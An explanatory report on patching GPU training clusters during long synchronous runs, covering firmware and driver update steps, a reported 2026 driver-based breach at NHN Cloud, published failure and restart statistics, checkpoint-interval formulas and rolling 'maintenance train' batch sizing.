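# Patching AI training clusters during long training runs

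## Why does patching a training cluster mean stopping machines?

An AI training cluster is a large group of servers on a fast shared network, working together to train a model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months. Nearly all the arithmetic happens on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations in parallel, but each server also runs an operating system, device drivers, and programs built into its circuit boards. Researchers and attackers keep finding security flaws in that software, and vendors keep publishing updates, called patches, to fix them.

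Most patches to the lower layers take effect only after the machine restarts, or at least after every program using its GPUs has stopped. The operator of a large website can restart a few servers at a time while the others handle visitors. Patching is harder during a training run because the run usually needs all its machines at the same time.

Each server in a cluster is called a node. It typically holds eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or update the node remotely. GPUs within a node exchange data over NVLink, a direct connection made by the chip company NVIDIA. Data travels between nodes over a network such as InfiniBand, through layers of switches. Newer systems extend NVLink across a whole rack. NVIDIA's user guide for these systems lists 18 compute trays per rack, each with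 two processors and four GPUs, and nine switch trays that connect the 72 GPUs. Each compute tray is in effect a node with half the usual number of GPUs, linked by NVLink to the other 17 trays.

Most large runs use synchronous training, in which all GPUs must finish each step together. Each replica, a group of nodes that together hold a full copy of the model, runs the model on its own slice of the training data and calculates how every weight should change to reduce the error. The replicas exchange these changes over the network, average them and apply the same average to their own copies of the weights before the next step begins. A large model doesn't fit on one node, so each node in a replica typically holds a part of the model that the others lack.

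A single missing node therefore stops the whole run. Its own replica can't compute anything without the missing part, and the other replicas can't finish the averaging without that replica's contribution. They wait until the software times out, and the run then has to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. In a run on 2,000 nodes, removing one node takes away 0.05% of the computing power but stops all progress until the restart.

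Even a node that stays in the run can cause problems if it slows down. In a 2024 engineering article about maintaining its training clusters, where the biggest jobs span thousands of servers, Meta called servers that are merely "a bit slower" extremely damaging, because all the others have to keep pace with them. A patch that leaves a few nodes slightly slower can therefore slow the whole run, so operators have reason to be careful with patches as well as reluctant to stop for them.

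### From the firmware up

How much a patch interrupts depends on which layer of software it changes. The lowest layer is firmware, which is stored on a device such as a motherboard, GPU, network card or management controller and runs beneath the operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, written for an eight-GPU server, gives different steps for activating new firmware on different components. New management-controller firmware needs only a reset of that controller. A new motherboard BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) or new firmware for the tray that carries the GPUs needs a power cycle of the whole system. New firmware for the root-of-trust chips, which check that other firmware is genuine, and for certain programmable logic chips takes effect only after someone disconnects and reconnects every power supply, by hand or through a remotely controlled power unit.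 Lenovo asks for the same kind of mains power cycle after an update to the network cards in its compute trays.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs above the firmware. It controls the hardware and isolates programs from one another. A node normally has to reboot to load a new kernel, although engineers can insert some fixes into a running one.

Programs use the GPU through the GPU driver, part of which runs as modules inside the operating system's kernel. The procedure in NVIDIA's *GPU Driver Upgrades* is to stop every program that uses the driver, unload the old modules, load the new ones and let programs use the driver again. This can be done without a reboot, but avoiding one makes little difference to a training job, which must stop anyway because all of its useful work is on the GPUs.

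The next layers up are the CUDA libraries, NVIDIA's standard code for running calculations on GPUs, and the job container, which packages the training program with the libraries it needs. Meta's main distinction is between what is in the container, which operators can simply restart, and the components below it, which may require a server reboot. However, an update near the top can also require one lower down, because a new CUDA version may need a new driver on every node the job uses.

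The switches have their own firmware and operating systems. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Switch Firmware Update Process*, a switch inside a rack reboots when it receives a new operating system, and needs a power cycle before some of its new firmware will load. The upgrade procedure in NVIDIA's manual for InfiniBand switches, which connect the nodes, also includes a power cycle or cold reboot.

| Layer | What an update interrupts | What makes the new version take effect | Source |
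|---|---|---|---|
| Management-controller firmware | The controller alone on an eight-GPU server; the node on rack-scale systems | Controller reset, or a power cycle of the tray | NVIDIA, NVIDIA |
| Root-of-trust and programmable-logic firmware | The node | Mains power off and on | NVIDIA |
| Network-card firmware | The node | Mains power off and on | Lenovo |
| Motherboard and GPU firmware | The node | System power cycle | NVIDIA |
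| Kernel | The node | Reboot | Meta |
| GPU driver | The node's GPUs and every program using them | Unloading and reloading kernel modules | NVIDIA |
| CUDA libraries and job container | A process | Restart of the job | Meta |
| NVLink switch software | Up to a whole rack | Switch reboot or power cycle | NVIDIA |
| InfiniBand switch software | The network, for traffic through that switch | Power cycle or cold reboot | NVIDIA |

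Every row in the table involves stopping a synchronous run, except a management controller reset and perhaps a switch that the network can route around. The rows differ in how much hardware also goes offline.

Rack-scale systems make that amount larger. NVIDIA lists ten separate update packages for one of these racks, covering the compute trays, network cards, NVLink switches and power shelves. Different versions don't always work well together. NVIDIA's *NVLink Switch Firmware Upgrade* calls for a coordinated upgrade of all the compute and NVLink shelves. A release for the GB300 rack that NVIDIA (2026) published in March required operators to bring every component in the rack to the same version or later.

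NVIDIA's *Known Issues* lists a fault in which NVLink traffic fails after only some of a rack's switch trays have rebooted. Operators can recover by restarting the controlling software once all the trays are back, or avoid the problem by rebooting every switch tray together. After firmware upgrades, NVIDIA's *Rack Reboot Sequence* prescribes a cold reboot of the rack before any workload runs again. A driver update can still apply to a single tray, but for much of the firmware, operators now in practice have to service a whole rack of 72 GPUs instead of one node of eight.

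### Draining a node

Operators rarely pull a node out from under its work. They drain it first, meaning that they stop giving it new work and remove or finish what it is already doing. Many clusters do this through Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that assigns containers to servers in units called pods. NVIDIA supplies an add-on for Kubernetes, the GPU Operator, which can replace drivers automatically. As NVIDIA describes it, the software takes each node through a fixed sequence:

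1. It marks the node as closed to new work, or "cordons" it.
2. It waits for a chosen set of jobs on the node to finish.
3. It deletes the pods that are using GPUs. If that fails, it can clear the node more thoroughly, provided the operator has enabled this.
4. It restarts the driver in its new version.
5. It checks that the new driver works.
6. It reopens the node.

The waiting step suits a cluster that runs many short jobs. If most jobs finish within hours, a cordoned node soon empties and nobody loses any work. A few nodes are always about to become free, so the update can move through the cluster steadily.

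When one job occupies the cluster for two months, a fix waits until the run ends. If the fix arrives at a random moment, the average wait is half the length of the run, which is 30 days for a 60-day run, and the longest is the full 60. No nodes are patched during the run, because they all belong to the same job and become free only when it ends.

By default, the software does not wait for running jobs before it upgrades a node. It deletes the GPU pods, by force if they have not gone within five minutes, and this halts the training run. An operator can tell it to wait for the training job instead, but the wait has no time limit unless someone sets one, so the node may stay unpatched for weeks. The software also upgrades one node at a time by default, so a run that restarted promptly after each upgrade could halt again at the next node. Operators have better ways of updating nodes in batches.

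### Installed and running

The usual measure of how well an operator handles patching is patch latency, the time from a fix becoming available to its running on every affected node. It includes qualification (testing the update on separate machines before it reaches production), waiting for nodes to drain, installation and restart. Patch latency keeps growing until the last affected node runs the fix, even if 99% of affected nodes already do.

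Installing an update puts the new code in storage, but the machine may keep executing the old code from memory until something restarts it. A server can have a corrected kernel on its disk for weeks while still running the flawed one. Firmware works the same way, which is why NVIDIA treats activation as a separate stage after the update. On NVLink switches, the status display has separate lines for the operating-system image in use now and the one that will load next. An inventory tool that reads only the installed version can make a cluster look fully patched when none of its nodes is running the fix.

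Operators can legitimately delay activating installed updates so that several fixes share one interruption, although the earliest fix then stays inactive the longest. They can install some of the switch firmware with an option that skips the reboot, and on the DGX B300 a single mains power cycle activates every component that has an update waiting.

Delaying patches for a long time can make a cluster less reliable as well as less secure. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for a fault that made GPUs hang after more than 60 days of continuous uptime. Nodes that restart every month would probably never hit this fault, so it is most likely to affect clusters that avoid restarts to protect a long run.

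### What an attacker could reach

The nodes in a training run hold the model's weights in GPU memory and usually have credentials to read and write its checkpoints. An attacker who controls the kernel or driver on those nodes may be able to copy or tamper with the weights, which can be very expensive to produce.

A breach in South Korea in late 2026 showed that attackers can break in through GPU drivers. *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026), by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the cloud provider NHN Cloud confirmed in a notice on 6 December that outsiders had accessed its service and installed malicious code. The first attempt, at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, targeted the company's data centre in Gwangju. That site houses the country's national AI computing centre, which local companies use to train models, according to Antipov's *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали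 национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* (2026).

NHN Cloud said the attacker got in through a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver. The attacker gained access to a container, and investigators later found malicious code on some hypervisors, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines and keeps customers separate. Some customers' virtual machines on an affected hypervisor had exchanged traffic with outside systems. The company blocked the attacker's addresses, isolated the nodes involved and revoked access rights that might have leaked.

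According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026), NHN Cloud has not identified the flaw or the driver version, or explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. KBY Technologies suggests a plausible route, which it labels as its own reading. Containers on a machine share its kernel, and the driver runs there with high privileges, so a driver flaw can let someone in a container reach the host. NHN Cloud has not confirmed any leak of personal data. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*, writes that the company acknowledged that content from services on customers' servers was exposed, but the other accounts don't include this and it needs better confirmation. None of the accounts mentions stolen model weights.

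The case also doesn't fully match that of a lab in the middle of a training run. NHN Cloud rents machines to more than 7,200 customers, and sharing a system gives an attacker more chances to run a container next to someone else's work. On a cluster used by only one lab, an attacker would probably need some other way in before a driver flaw became useful.

Whether faster patching would have prevented the breach depends on which flaw the attacker used. NVIDIA had disclosed five high-severity driver flaws and released updates on 30 September, but ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) treats any link between them and the breach as unknown. If the attacker used one of the five, the fix had been available for 60 days before the first recorded attempt. If NVIDIA had not yet fixed the flaw, no patching schedule would have closed it in time. NHN Cloud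 says it has applied security patches since the breach but does not say which.

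## How often do large training runs stop anyway, and what does a stop cost?

Large training runs stop several times a day because hardware or software fails. Halting a run for a patch adds one stop to the dozens or hundreds that will happen anyway. How much the extra stop matters depends on how often runs stop and how much time each stop wastes. Several companies have published figures for both.

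*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, an average of one every 2.8 hours. Meta classed 419 of them as unexpected and attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

The other 47 were planned. They include automated maintenance, such as firmware upgrades, and stops that operators made to change the run's configuration or data, but Meta doesn't give the split. Meta also reports that maintenance, including firmware and Linux kernel upgrades, interrupted training at least once a day, which would mean at least 54 interruptions in 54 days. Meta counted unplanned maintenance on individual servers among the unexpected interruptions, which may explain why this figure is higher than 47. Even with these upgrades, effective training time exceeded 90%.

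*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine stops a day, or one every 2.6 hours. Effective training time was 95% to 97%. Server maintenance caused 42 of the 678 interruptions (6.2%), or slightly more than one every two days.

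ByteDance runs a system called ByteRobust that detects failures and restarts training automatically. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on two jobs that used 9,600 GPUs. The first had 175 incidents in three months, including 20 restarts to change code or data. The second had 125 incidents in one month, including 31 such restarts. The second job trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of input, and Wan and colleagues link the job's extra rollbacks and restarts to the many custom optimizations in its code.

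Two other sources cover smaller runs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, where training jobs used 60 of the 63 servers. Training sessions ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, or about once every 56 hours. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 103 recoveries in a 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs.

The last column of this table converts all these figures to one unit, assuming eight GPUs per server.

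| Run | GPUs in use | Average time between stops | Stops per 1,000 servers a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, all stops | 16,384 | 2.8 hours | 4.2 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 3, unexpected stops only | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 3.8 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Meta's newer job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 2.3 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | 12 hours | 1.6 | Wan and colleagues |
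| ByteDance, one-month job | 9,600 | 5.8 hours | 3.5 | Wan and colleagues |
| Reflection AI's pretraining run | 6,144 | 5.1 hours | 6.1 | Reflection AI |
| B200 cluster | 480 | 56 hours | 7.1 | Lablup |

The counts don't all cover the same events. Lablup's count includes only sessions that ended abnormally, while ByteDance's includes deliberate restarts. Other authors also quote the Llama 3 figure loosely. For example, Wan and colleagues describe it as a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that interval counts every interruption, including planned ones.

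### Do failures grow in step with the cluster?

If servers fail independently and any failure stops the run, doubling the servers should double the number of stops. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) tests this with 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters. For jobs of 32 GPUs and more, the time between failures fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of GPUs, though the fit is loose in places. The study projects 1.8 hours between failures at 16,384 GPUs, which implies about 29 hours at 1,024 GPUs, but it reports 7.9 hours for jobs of that size.

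The rule works much less well between clusters. The rates in the table differ by more than a factor of four, and the smallest cluster has the highest. The age of the hardware and the state of the software seem to matter at least as much as size. Even within one of Meta's research clusters, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days over a year. A driver bug was the main cause of failures there in late 2023, until engineers resolved it. A driver patch later fixed a separate fault in which GPUs stopped responding. So stopping a run to install a patch can prevent later stops.

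This variation makes it hard to predict how often a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop. At the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a run that size, on 12,500 servers, would have about 29 failures a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues instead give one every 18 minutes, or 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers a day, which is nearly three times the rate they measured at 32,000 GPUs.

Meta doesn't explain how it arrived at 18 minutes, and calls the figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. It may come from the older research clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* projects 0.23 hours between failures at 131,072 GPUs, which scales to almost exactly 18 minutes at 100,000. If Meta did reuse the older rate, the gap would mostly reflect how much more reliable the 32,000-GPU job was after engineers had dealt with particular faults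 and removed misbehaving GPUs. It would be weak evidence about how failures change at larger sizes.

The network is another possible explanation, because a cluster of this size spans several buildings and needs more links and switches. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPU clusters, repeats an estimate that if each link between a server and its switch failed once in five years, a job on 100,000 GPUs would see its first failure within half an hour. Meta's own data suggest that assumption is too pessimistic. At that rate, with one such link per GPU, the 32,000-GPU job would have had about 18 link failures a day, but network switches and cables stopped it only about once every two days. The longer connections between buildings could still be less reliable than those within a building.

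Planning should therefore use a range of stop rates. The rates in the table give between 3 and 14 stops a day for 2,000 nodes, and one stop every 16 to 71 minutes for 100,000 GPUs.

### What a checkpoint saves

A run resumes from a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. The optimizer state is often several times larger than the weights. A checkpoint also records how far the run has got through its training data, so that the resumed run neither skips nor repeats any. For the 102-billion-parameter model on Lablup's cluster, each checkpoint was about 1.3 terabytes.

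Replicas hold identical weights, so only one of them has to save its copy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FFTrainer*, describe the usual method as saving first to memory and then to storage. In outline, it works like this:

1. The GPUs finish a training step, so that all parts of the checkpoint come from the same moment.
2. Each GPU copies its part from its own memory into the main memory of its server. The GPUs can't change the weights until this copy is complete.
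3. The GPUs go on to the next steps while the servers write the copy to shared storage in the background.
4. When every server has finished writing, the new checkpoint becomes the point from which the run would restart.

If the run stops during the third step, it has to restart from the previous checkpoint. The background work can also slow training because it takes up bandwidth between the GPUs and main memory. In one measurement by Zhao and colleagues, background saving made each training step take seven times as long.

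ByteRobust avoids most of this delay by sending checkpoint data in small pieces when training isn't using the network. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, it saved a checkpoint after every step and held up training for no more than 0.04 seconds each time. A standard method that makes the GPUs wait for the whole save took 7 to 13 seconds.

ByteRobust keeps its checkpoints in the memory and on the local drives of the servers, with a second copy on another server in case one fails. A full stop that reboots every node erases all the copies in memory, so the operator then needs a checkpoint on local drives or in shared storage. Salpekar and colleagues write one to storage every 100 steps for this purpose. With steps of about 20 seconds, saves are about 33 minutes apart, so an operator should request a fresh save before rebooting the whole cluster.

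### How often to save

Saving more often takes time away from training but reduces the work lost in a failure. The usual way to balance the two is a formula called the Young–Daly interval.

Suppose that each save holds up training for a time δ, that the run saves once every T, and that failures come once every M on average. Saving then uses a share δ/T of the run's time. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, T/2. This happens once every M, which makes the share of time lost to repeated work T/(2M). The total loss is:

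δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term shrinks as the interval gets longer, while the second grows. The total is lowest where its slope with respect to T is zero:

−δ/T² + 1/(2M) = 0

Solving for T gives the best interval:

T = √(2δM)

Each failure also adds restart time, but that time doesn't depend on T, so it doesn't affect the answer. The formula applies when failures occur at random at a steady rate and saving takes much less time than the interval between saves.

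With a 30-second save and 2.6 hours (156 minutes) between failures, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 0.5 × 156), or about 12.5 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take 4% of the time, for a total of 8% before restarts. Meta lost only 3–5% at this failure rate, including restarts, so its saves must hold up training for much less than 30 seconds. If the GPUs wait one second per save, the best interval falls to 2.3 minutes and the total loss to 1.5%. At ByteRobust's 0.04 seconds, the best interval is about 27 seconds, close to the length of one step in Meta's runs.

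Missing the best interval by a moderate amount wastes little time overall. For most of Lablup's measurement period, the run saved every 134 minutes, although the formula recommended 45. This raised the share of time spent on saving and repeating work from about 1.3% to 2.2%. The effect was more noticeable at each failure, since the 23 abnormal endings destroyed an average of 59 minutes of work each.

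### From the stop to the next training step

A run can't restart until someone or something notices that it has stopped. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, waits ten minutes by default for a GPU that has stopped responding. Automated checks are much faster, and ByteRobust detects most network, GPU and operating-system faults within 2 to 60 seconds.

Salpekar and colleagues divide the restart that follows into four parts. The first is finding nodes, which can take five minutes if the software releases all its nodes and requests a new set, but far less if spare nodes are ready to replace the failed ones. The second is rebuilding the GPUs' network connections. This took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, or about twelve times as long for six times as many GPUs. The third is starting the training software, running health checks and loading the checkpoint, which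 takes about as long on a large cluster as on a smaller one. The fourth is the first training step, which is slow because the GPUs have to compile code and load the first batches of data.

Lao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *TrainMover*, obtained a similar breakdown from a large cloud provider, for jobs on 8,192 GPUs.

| Stage | Salpekar and colleagues, up to 98,000 GPUs | Lao and colleagues, 8,192 GPUs |
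|---|---|---|
| Stopping the old job | Not listed separately | 0.5 minutes |
| Finding nodes | Up to 5 minutes, less with spare nodes | 1.5 minutes |
| Rebuilding connections | 17 to about 200 seconds, depending on size | 1.1 minutes |
| Loading the checkpoint | Changes little with size | 1.6 minutes |
| Warm-up or first step | Several minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Total | Up to 10 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

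Meta's timings are approximate. Tests at this size are so expensive that the team couldn't repeat them to average out the variation between restarts.

A ten-minute restart matters a great deal if failures are frequent. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a failure every 18 minutes would leave only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. They use this to argue for their own method, which lets most of the cluster continue while one part recovers. The 44% doesn't account for repeated work, so the real figure for an ordinary run would be lower. With a failure every 50 minutes, the same restart would leave 80%. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the 18-minute figure, which they don't explain.

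Restarts can take much longer than ten minutes, even on small clusters. On Lablup's 60 servers, loading the checkpoint and training data took a median of 31 minutes, with the servers reading at only about a fifth of the storage system's maximum speed. Early in the project, starting a job took more than eight hours because the 60 servers were sending the storage system huge numbers of small requests at once. The problem hadn't appeared in tests on two to four servers. After the engineers reorganized the data files and adjusted the storage system, starting took less than eight minutes.

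At Reflection AI, the median time to the first step after a stop was 9.7 minutes, but training took longer to return to full speed. Only 77.0% of the run's time was productive, although the share reached 92.3% after fixes.

The average time lost per stop, including detection, repeated work and slow recovery, is the total time lost divided by the number of stops. It is about 70 minutes for Reflection AI's whole run, at most 17 minutes for Llama 3, between 5 and 8 minutes for Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and roughly 22 minutes for ByteDance's three-month job, which peaked at 97% effective training time. These averages include any other losses during the run, so they probably overstate the time lost to stops. Even so, they suggest that the quality of the recovery system matters more than the size of the cluster.

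### Planned and unplanned stops

An unplanned stop loses all the work done since the last checkpoint. The operator can save a new checkpoint before a planned stop, so the run repeats almost nothing. The operator also doesn't have to spend time detecting a fault or finding the node responsible.

In Lablup's records, runs lost between 3 and 6 minutes of work when operators ended sessions shortly after a checkpoint, and two to three hours when they failed unexpectedly in the middle or later part of a checkpoint interval.

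The difference is smaller for a run that saves more often, but still substantial. If a run saves every 30 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart, an unplanned stop loses about 26 minutes on average: 15 for repeated work, 10 for the restart and 1 for detection. A planned stop loses about 10.5 minutes, including a 30-second save. On 32,000 GPUs, that is about 13,900 GPU-hours for the unplanned stop and 5,600 for the planned one.

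A training job gets this benefit only if the people or software maintaining the servers warn it in time to save, which doesn't always happen. Salpekar and colleagues list all 42 of their maintenance interruptions as unexpected, and Meta classified some of the maintenance during the Llama 3 run as unexpected too. If a maintenance tool reboots a node without warning, the run loses as much work as it would in a crash.

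A run that recovers well from failures loses little time to a short planned stop. In 60 days, a job like Meta's on 32,000 GPUs would stop about 550 times. A planned 10.5-minute stop each week would add about nine stops and 90 minutes in total, or 0.1% of the run. By comparison, raising effective training time from 95% to 97% would save 29 hours over the same period.

ByteDance combines some updates with stops that would have happened anyway. Its ByteRobust system applies urgent fixes to the training code at once, but holds less important changes until the next failure. If no failure occurs within a set time, such as 24 hours, it stops the run and applies them. Because the system leaves the existing job environment in place, such an update takes about a minute even on 16,384 GPUs, compared with nearly 13 minutes when the whole job goes back in the queue.

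One risk is that the run won't restart properly. Lablup's cluster used new hardware with software that was still unsettled, and only 13 of the 104 sessions that staff started by hand ever reached training. Automatic retries eventually worked in 4 of 12 cases, and one of the failures included 30 attempts in a row. Maintenance caused some of the trouble. After one hardware replacement, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the job couldn't start for hours because too few servers were usable. An operator whose restarts often fail has good reason to avoid extra ones, even if the average restart is short.

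### Time spent on the patch itself

The restart times above assume that enough healthy nodes are available straight away. After an ordinary failure, this is usually true, because one or two spare nodes replace the faulty ones. In a full stop for patching, the run can't restart until the nodes have installed the update, rebooted and passed their checks.

Patching causes a separate loss of GPU time that depends on how long the nodes are out of service. Suppose, for illustration, that patching takes one hour and the operator patches all the nodes at once. A run on 32,000 GPUs would still lose 5,600 GPU-hours to saving and restarting, and it would lose another 32,000 during patching. A faster checkpoint system would reduce only the time lost to saving and restarting. To reduce the larger loss, the operator needs a quicker patching process or spare nodes that can do the work in the meantime.

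Most operators have few spare servers. Lablup's cluster had three for a 60-server job, and staff often used them to isolate servers they suspected of running slowly. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover simultaneous failures 99% of the time, which came to four for a 1,024-server job. Lao and colleagues cite a larger reserve of 6% at Alibaba.

An operator could avoid extra stops by patching the spares first and letting them replace nodes that fail, but this would be very slow. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, even if every interruption led to a replacement, patched nodes would make up only about 14% of the cluster after 60 days. To patch the rest within days, the operator has to take working nodes out of service.

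## How do operators update a fleet a few machines at a time?

In a rolling update, operators patch a cluster without shutting all of it down by taking a small batch of nodes out of service, updating it, returning it and moving on to the next batch. A synchronous training run can continue during a rolling update only if patched spare nodes replace the nodes that leave, and it has to pause for each swap. Meta maintains almost all of its fleet, including its GPU clusters, with rolling updates, which it calls "maintenance trains".

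### Maintenance trains

A train works its way round the fleet in a cycle. The batch of capacity that it takes out at one time is the maintenance domain. For each domain, the steps are:

1. Drain the nodes.
2. Apply every update that is waiting for them.
3. Verify that they work and perform normally.
4. Return them to production and move on to the next domain.

Meta promises its internal users that all capacity except one domain is running at any moment, and that every server gets a maintenance visit within a fixed period. It doesn't say how long that period is. A new update joins a cycle already in progress, so the nodes next in line get it first, while those just visited wait for almost a full cycle. Updates that are slow to install may need several cycles.

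Doing all of a node's pending maintenance at once reduces interruptions. Meta reported in 2024 that its system had more than 50 components to keep up to date and more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation. If each had needed its own drain and reboot, nodes would have spent far more time out of service.

Verifying a node can take longer than updating it. At Reflection AI, every node that returns from repair must pass a 2 to 2.5 hour test that puts the GPUs, the processors and the connections between them under load. The company doesn't mention requiring this test after routine patches, but an operator who wanted the same assurance about patched nodes would have to add those hours to each batch.

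Several operations often need the same node at once, such as a kernel update and a repair to its rack's switch. Meta's scheduler for disruptive work, OpsPlanner, handles about a million operations a day. It finds operations that overlap, puts them in a safe order and manages the handover from one to the next, so that they can't block each other. It also takes nodes out of production and returns them only once they have the updates they need. Without that check, a server that missed an update during repair could come back weeks later with its old, vulnerable software.

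OpsPlanner also protects two reserves of capacity, one for planned maintenance and one for failures. If either runs out, the trains stop automatically. An update that breaks nodes would trigger this stop, but a run of unrelated hardware faults could too. Meta's automation also removes an update from the trains if it keeps failing, and releases new updates in phases so that only well-tested ones reach the whole fleet.

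Meta briefly mentions emergency trains as one way to react when something goes wrong. An emergency train presumably carries one fix through the fleet outside the normal cycle, but Meta doesn't explain how fast these trains run or which of the usual checks they skip.

*From ASIC to Fleet*, a later paper from Meta (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026), gives speeds for firmware updates to a network card that Meta designed and installed in hundreds of thousands of general-purpose servers. These servers aren't GPU nodes, but Meta maintains them with the same kind of train. With trains alone, new firmware took about 60 days to reach 90% of the servers and more than 120 days to reach all of them.

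The end of the rollout was slow because the trains updated a sled, a removable unit holding several of these servers, only if every server in it was healthy. One server in repair therefore blocked updates to the others in its sled, which left 5% to 10% of the fleet without updates. In one incident, a firmware bug stopped about 3% of the cards from starting their servers over the network. The broken servers went into repair, and the trains then skipped their sleds, including the servers that needed the fix. Gupta and colleagues count this among a dozen or more gaps in tools and procedures that turned a one-week fix into a six-week recovery.

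Meta's engineers responded with a second tool that goes directly to the servers that need an update. An operator specifies the firmware version and the servers that should get it. The tool finds those servers, divides them into phases, checks that no other maintenance conflicts and that the region has enough spare capacity, and drains only the servers that share a card. It uses the same installation code as the trains, so the engineers didn't have to test a second method. In one release it performed 35% of the upgrades, and the rollout finished in under four weeks.

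### Different versions in the same job

During a rolling update, patched and unpatched nodes work side by side, sometimes in the same training job. Meta permits this for the lower layers, such as firmware and the operating system. The software inside the job's container, including the CUDA library, is always the same on every node.

Meta requires identical job software on every node, but not identical firmware and kernels, mainly for practical reasons. A job can change its own software on every node in a single restart, while the lower layers can take hours to install. If those layers also had to match, Meta would have to update the whole cluster in one window, which it considers workable in smaller environments but too risky and impractical in its own.

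Mixing versions works only if each new version is compatible with the old one still running on other nodes. Meta has found few outright incompatibilities apart from the CUDA version, although reaching this point took careful testing and close work with vendors. Differences between nodes still make faults harder to trace. If one node in thousands is slow, engineers have to consider whether its firmware is the cause.

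When a new CUDA version needs a newer driver, an operator can roll out the driver while the job keeps its old container, then switch containers once every node has the new driver. This works only if the new driver also supports the old CUDA version. Meta has separate tools for the rare upgrades that break compatibility.

A job with mixed versions still has the security flaw. A single unpatched node may give an attacker access to the checkpoints for the whole model, so patching 90% of the nodes may reduce the risk by far less than 90%.

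### How large should a batch be?

Meta sizes its maintenance domains by weighing reserve capacity against job interruptions. Smaller domains need less reserve capacity but interrupt jobs more often. Meta hasn't published a formula, but a simple model shows the tradeoff.

Suppose a synchronous run uses N nodes and the operator keeps another d nodes as spares. The operator patches the spares, pauses the run, swaps them for d unpatched nodes and resumes the run. The operator then patches the nodes that were removed and repeats the process until every node in the run is patched. If this takes a period H, the run pauses N/d times in that period.

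Each pause lasts for a time c and leaves all N nodes idle, so it costs Nc in node-hours. The pauses in one period cost:

(N/d) × Nc = N²c/d

The spare nodes do no training for the whole period, which costs dH. The total is:

N²c/d + dH

A larger batch reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope with respect to d is zero:

−N²c/d² + H = 0

Solving for d gives the best batch size:

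d = N√(c/H)

At this size the two costs are equal. The number of pauses, N/d, is then √(H/c), which doesn't depend on the size of the cluster.

Suppose a fleet has 2,000 nodes, each pause lasts 10 minutes, and operators update every node once every 30 days, or 43,200 minutes. The best batch size, as a fraction of the fleet, is the square root of 10/43,200, which is 0.0152, or about 30 nodes. The run then pauses about 66 times for a total of 11 hours, or 1.5% of the month, and the spare nodes use another 1.5% of the node-hours. The table compares other batch sizes, with overhead shown as a share of the run's total node-hours.

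| Nodes per batch | Pauses in 30 days | Cost of pauses | Cost of spare nodes | Total cost | Time to patch each batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 46.3% | 0.05% | 46.3% | 22 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 4.6% | 0.5% | 5.1% | 3.6 hours |
| 30 | 67 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 11 hours |
| 60 | 33 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 22 hours |
| 120 | 17 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 43 hours |

The exact batch size matters little near the optimum, since the total stays below 3.4% anywhere between 20 and 45 nodes. Very small batches push the total much higher, because every pause stops all 2,000 nodes, however few of them change.

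This is an illustrative model, and it depends on several assumptions:

- One run occupies all N nodes.
- Each pause has the same length, whatever the batch size.
- Spare nodes do nothing useful while they wait.
- Every batch is ready before the next exchange.
- An idle hour costs the same on a spare node as on a node in the run.

Some experimental evidence supports the assumption about pauses. Lao and colleagues built a system that prepares replacement nodes in the background, and tested it on small clusters by moving between 4% and 33% of a job's GPUs at once. Training never paused for more than 6.15 seconds. An ordinary restart behaves similarly but is slower. In the same tests, replacing even 4% of the machines made all of them restart and reload a checkpoint, which took 138 seconds.

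The assumption about spare nodes is less realistic. A run needs some spares for hardware failures anyway, so attributing their full cost to patching overstates the cost of a rolling update.

The model also counts every pause as an addition to the run's other stops. A 2,000-node run already stops between 3 and 14 times a day for other reasons, or at least 90 times in 30 days. An operator who swapped in each patched batch during those stops would need few or perhaps no extra pauses. The time needed to patch a batch would then matter more than the time lost to pauses.

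### Where the spare nodes wait

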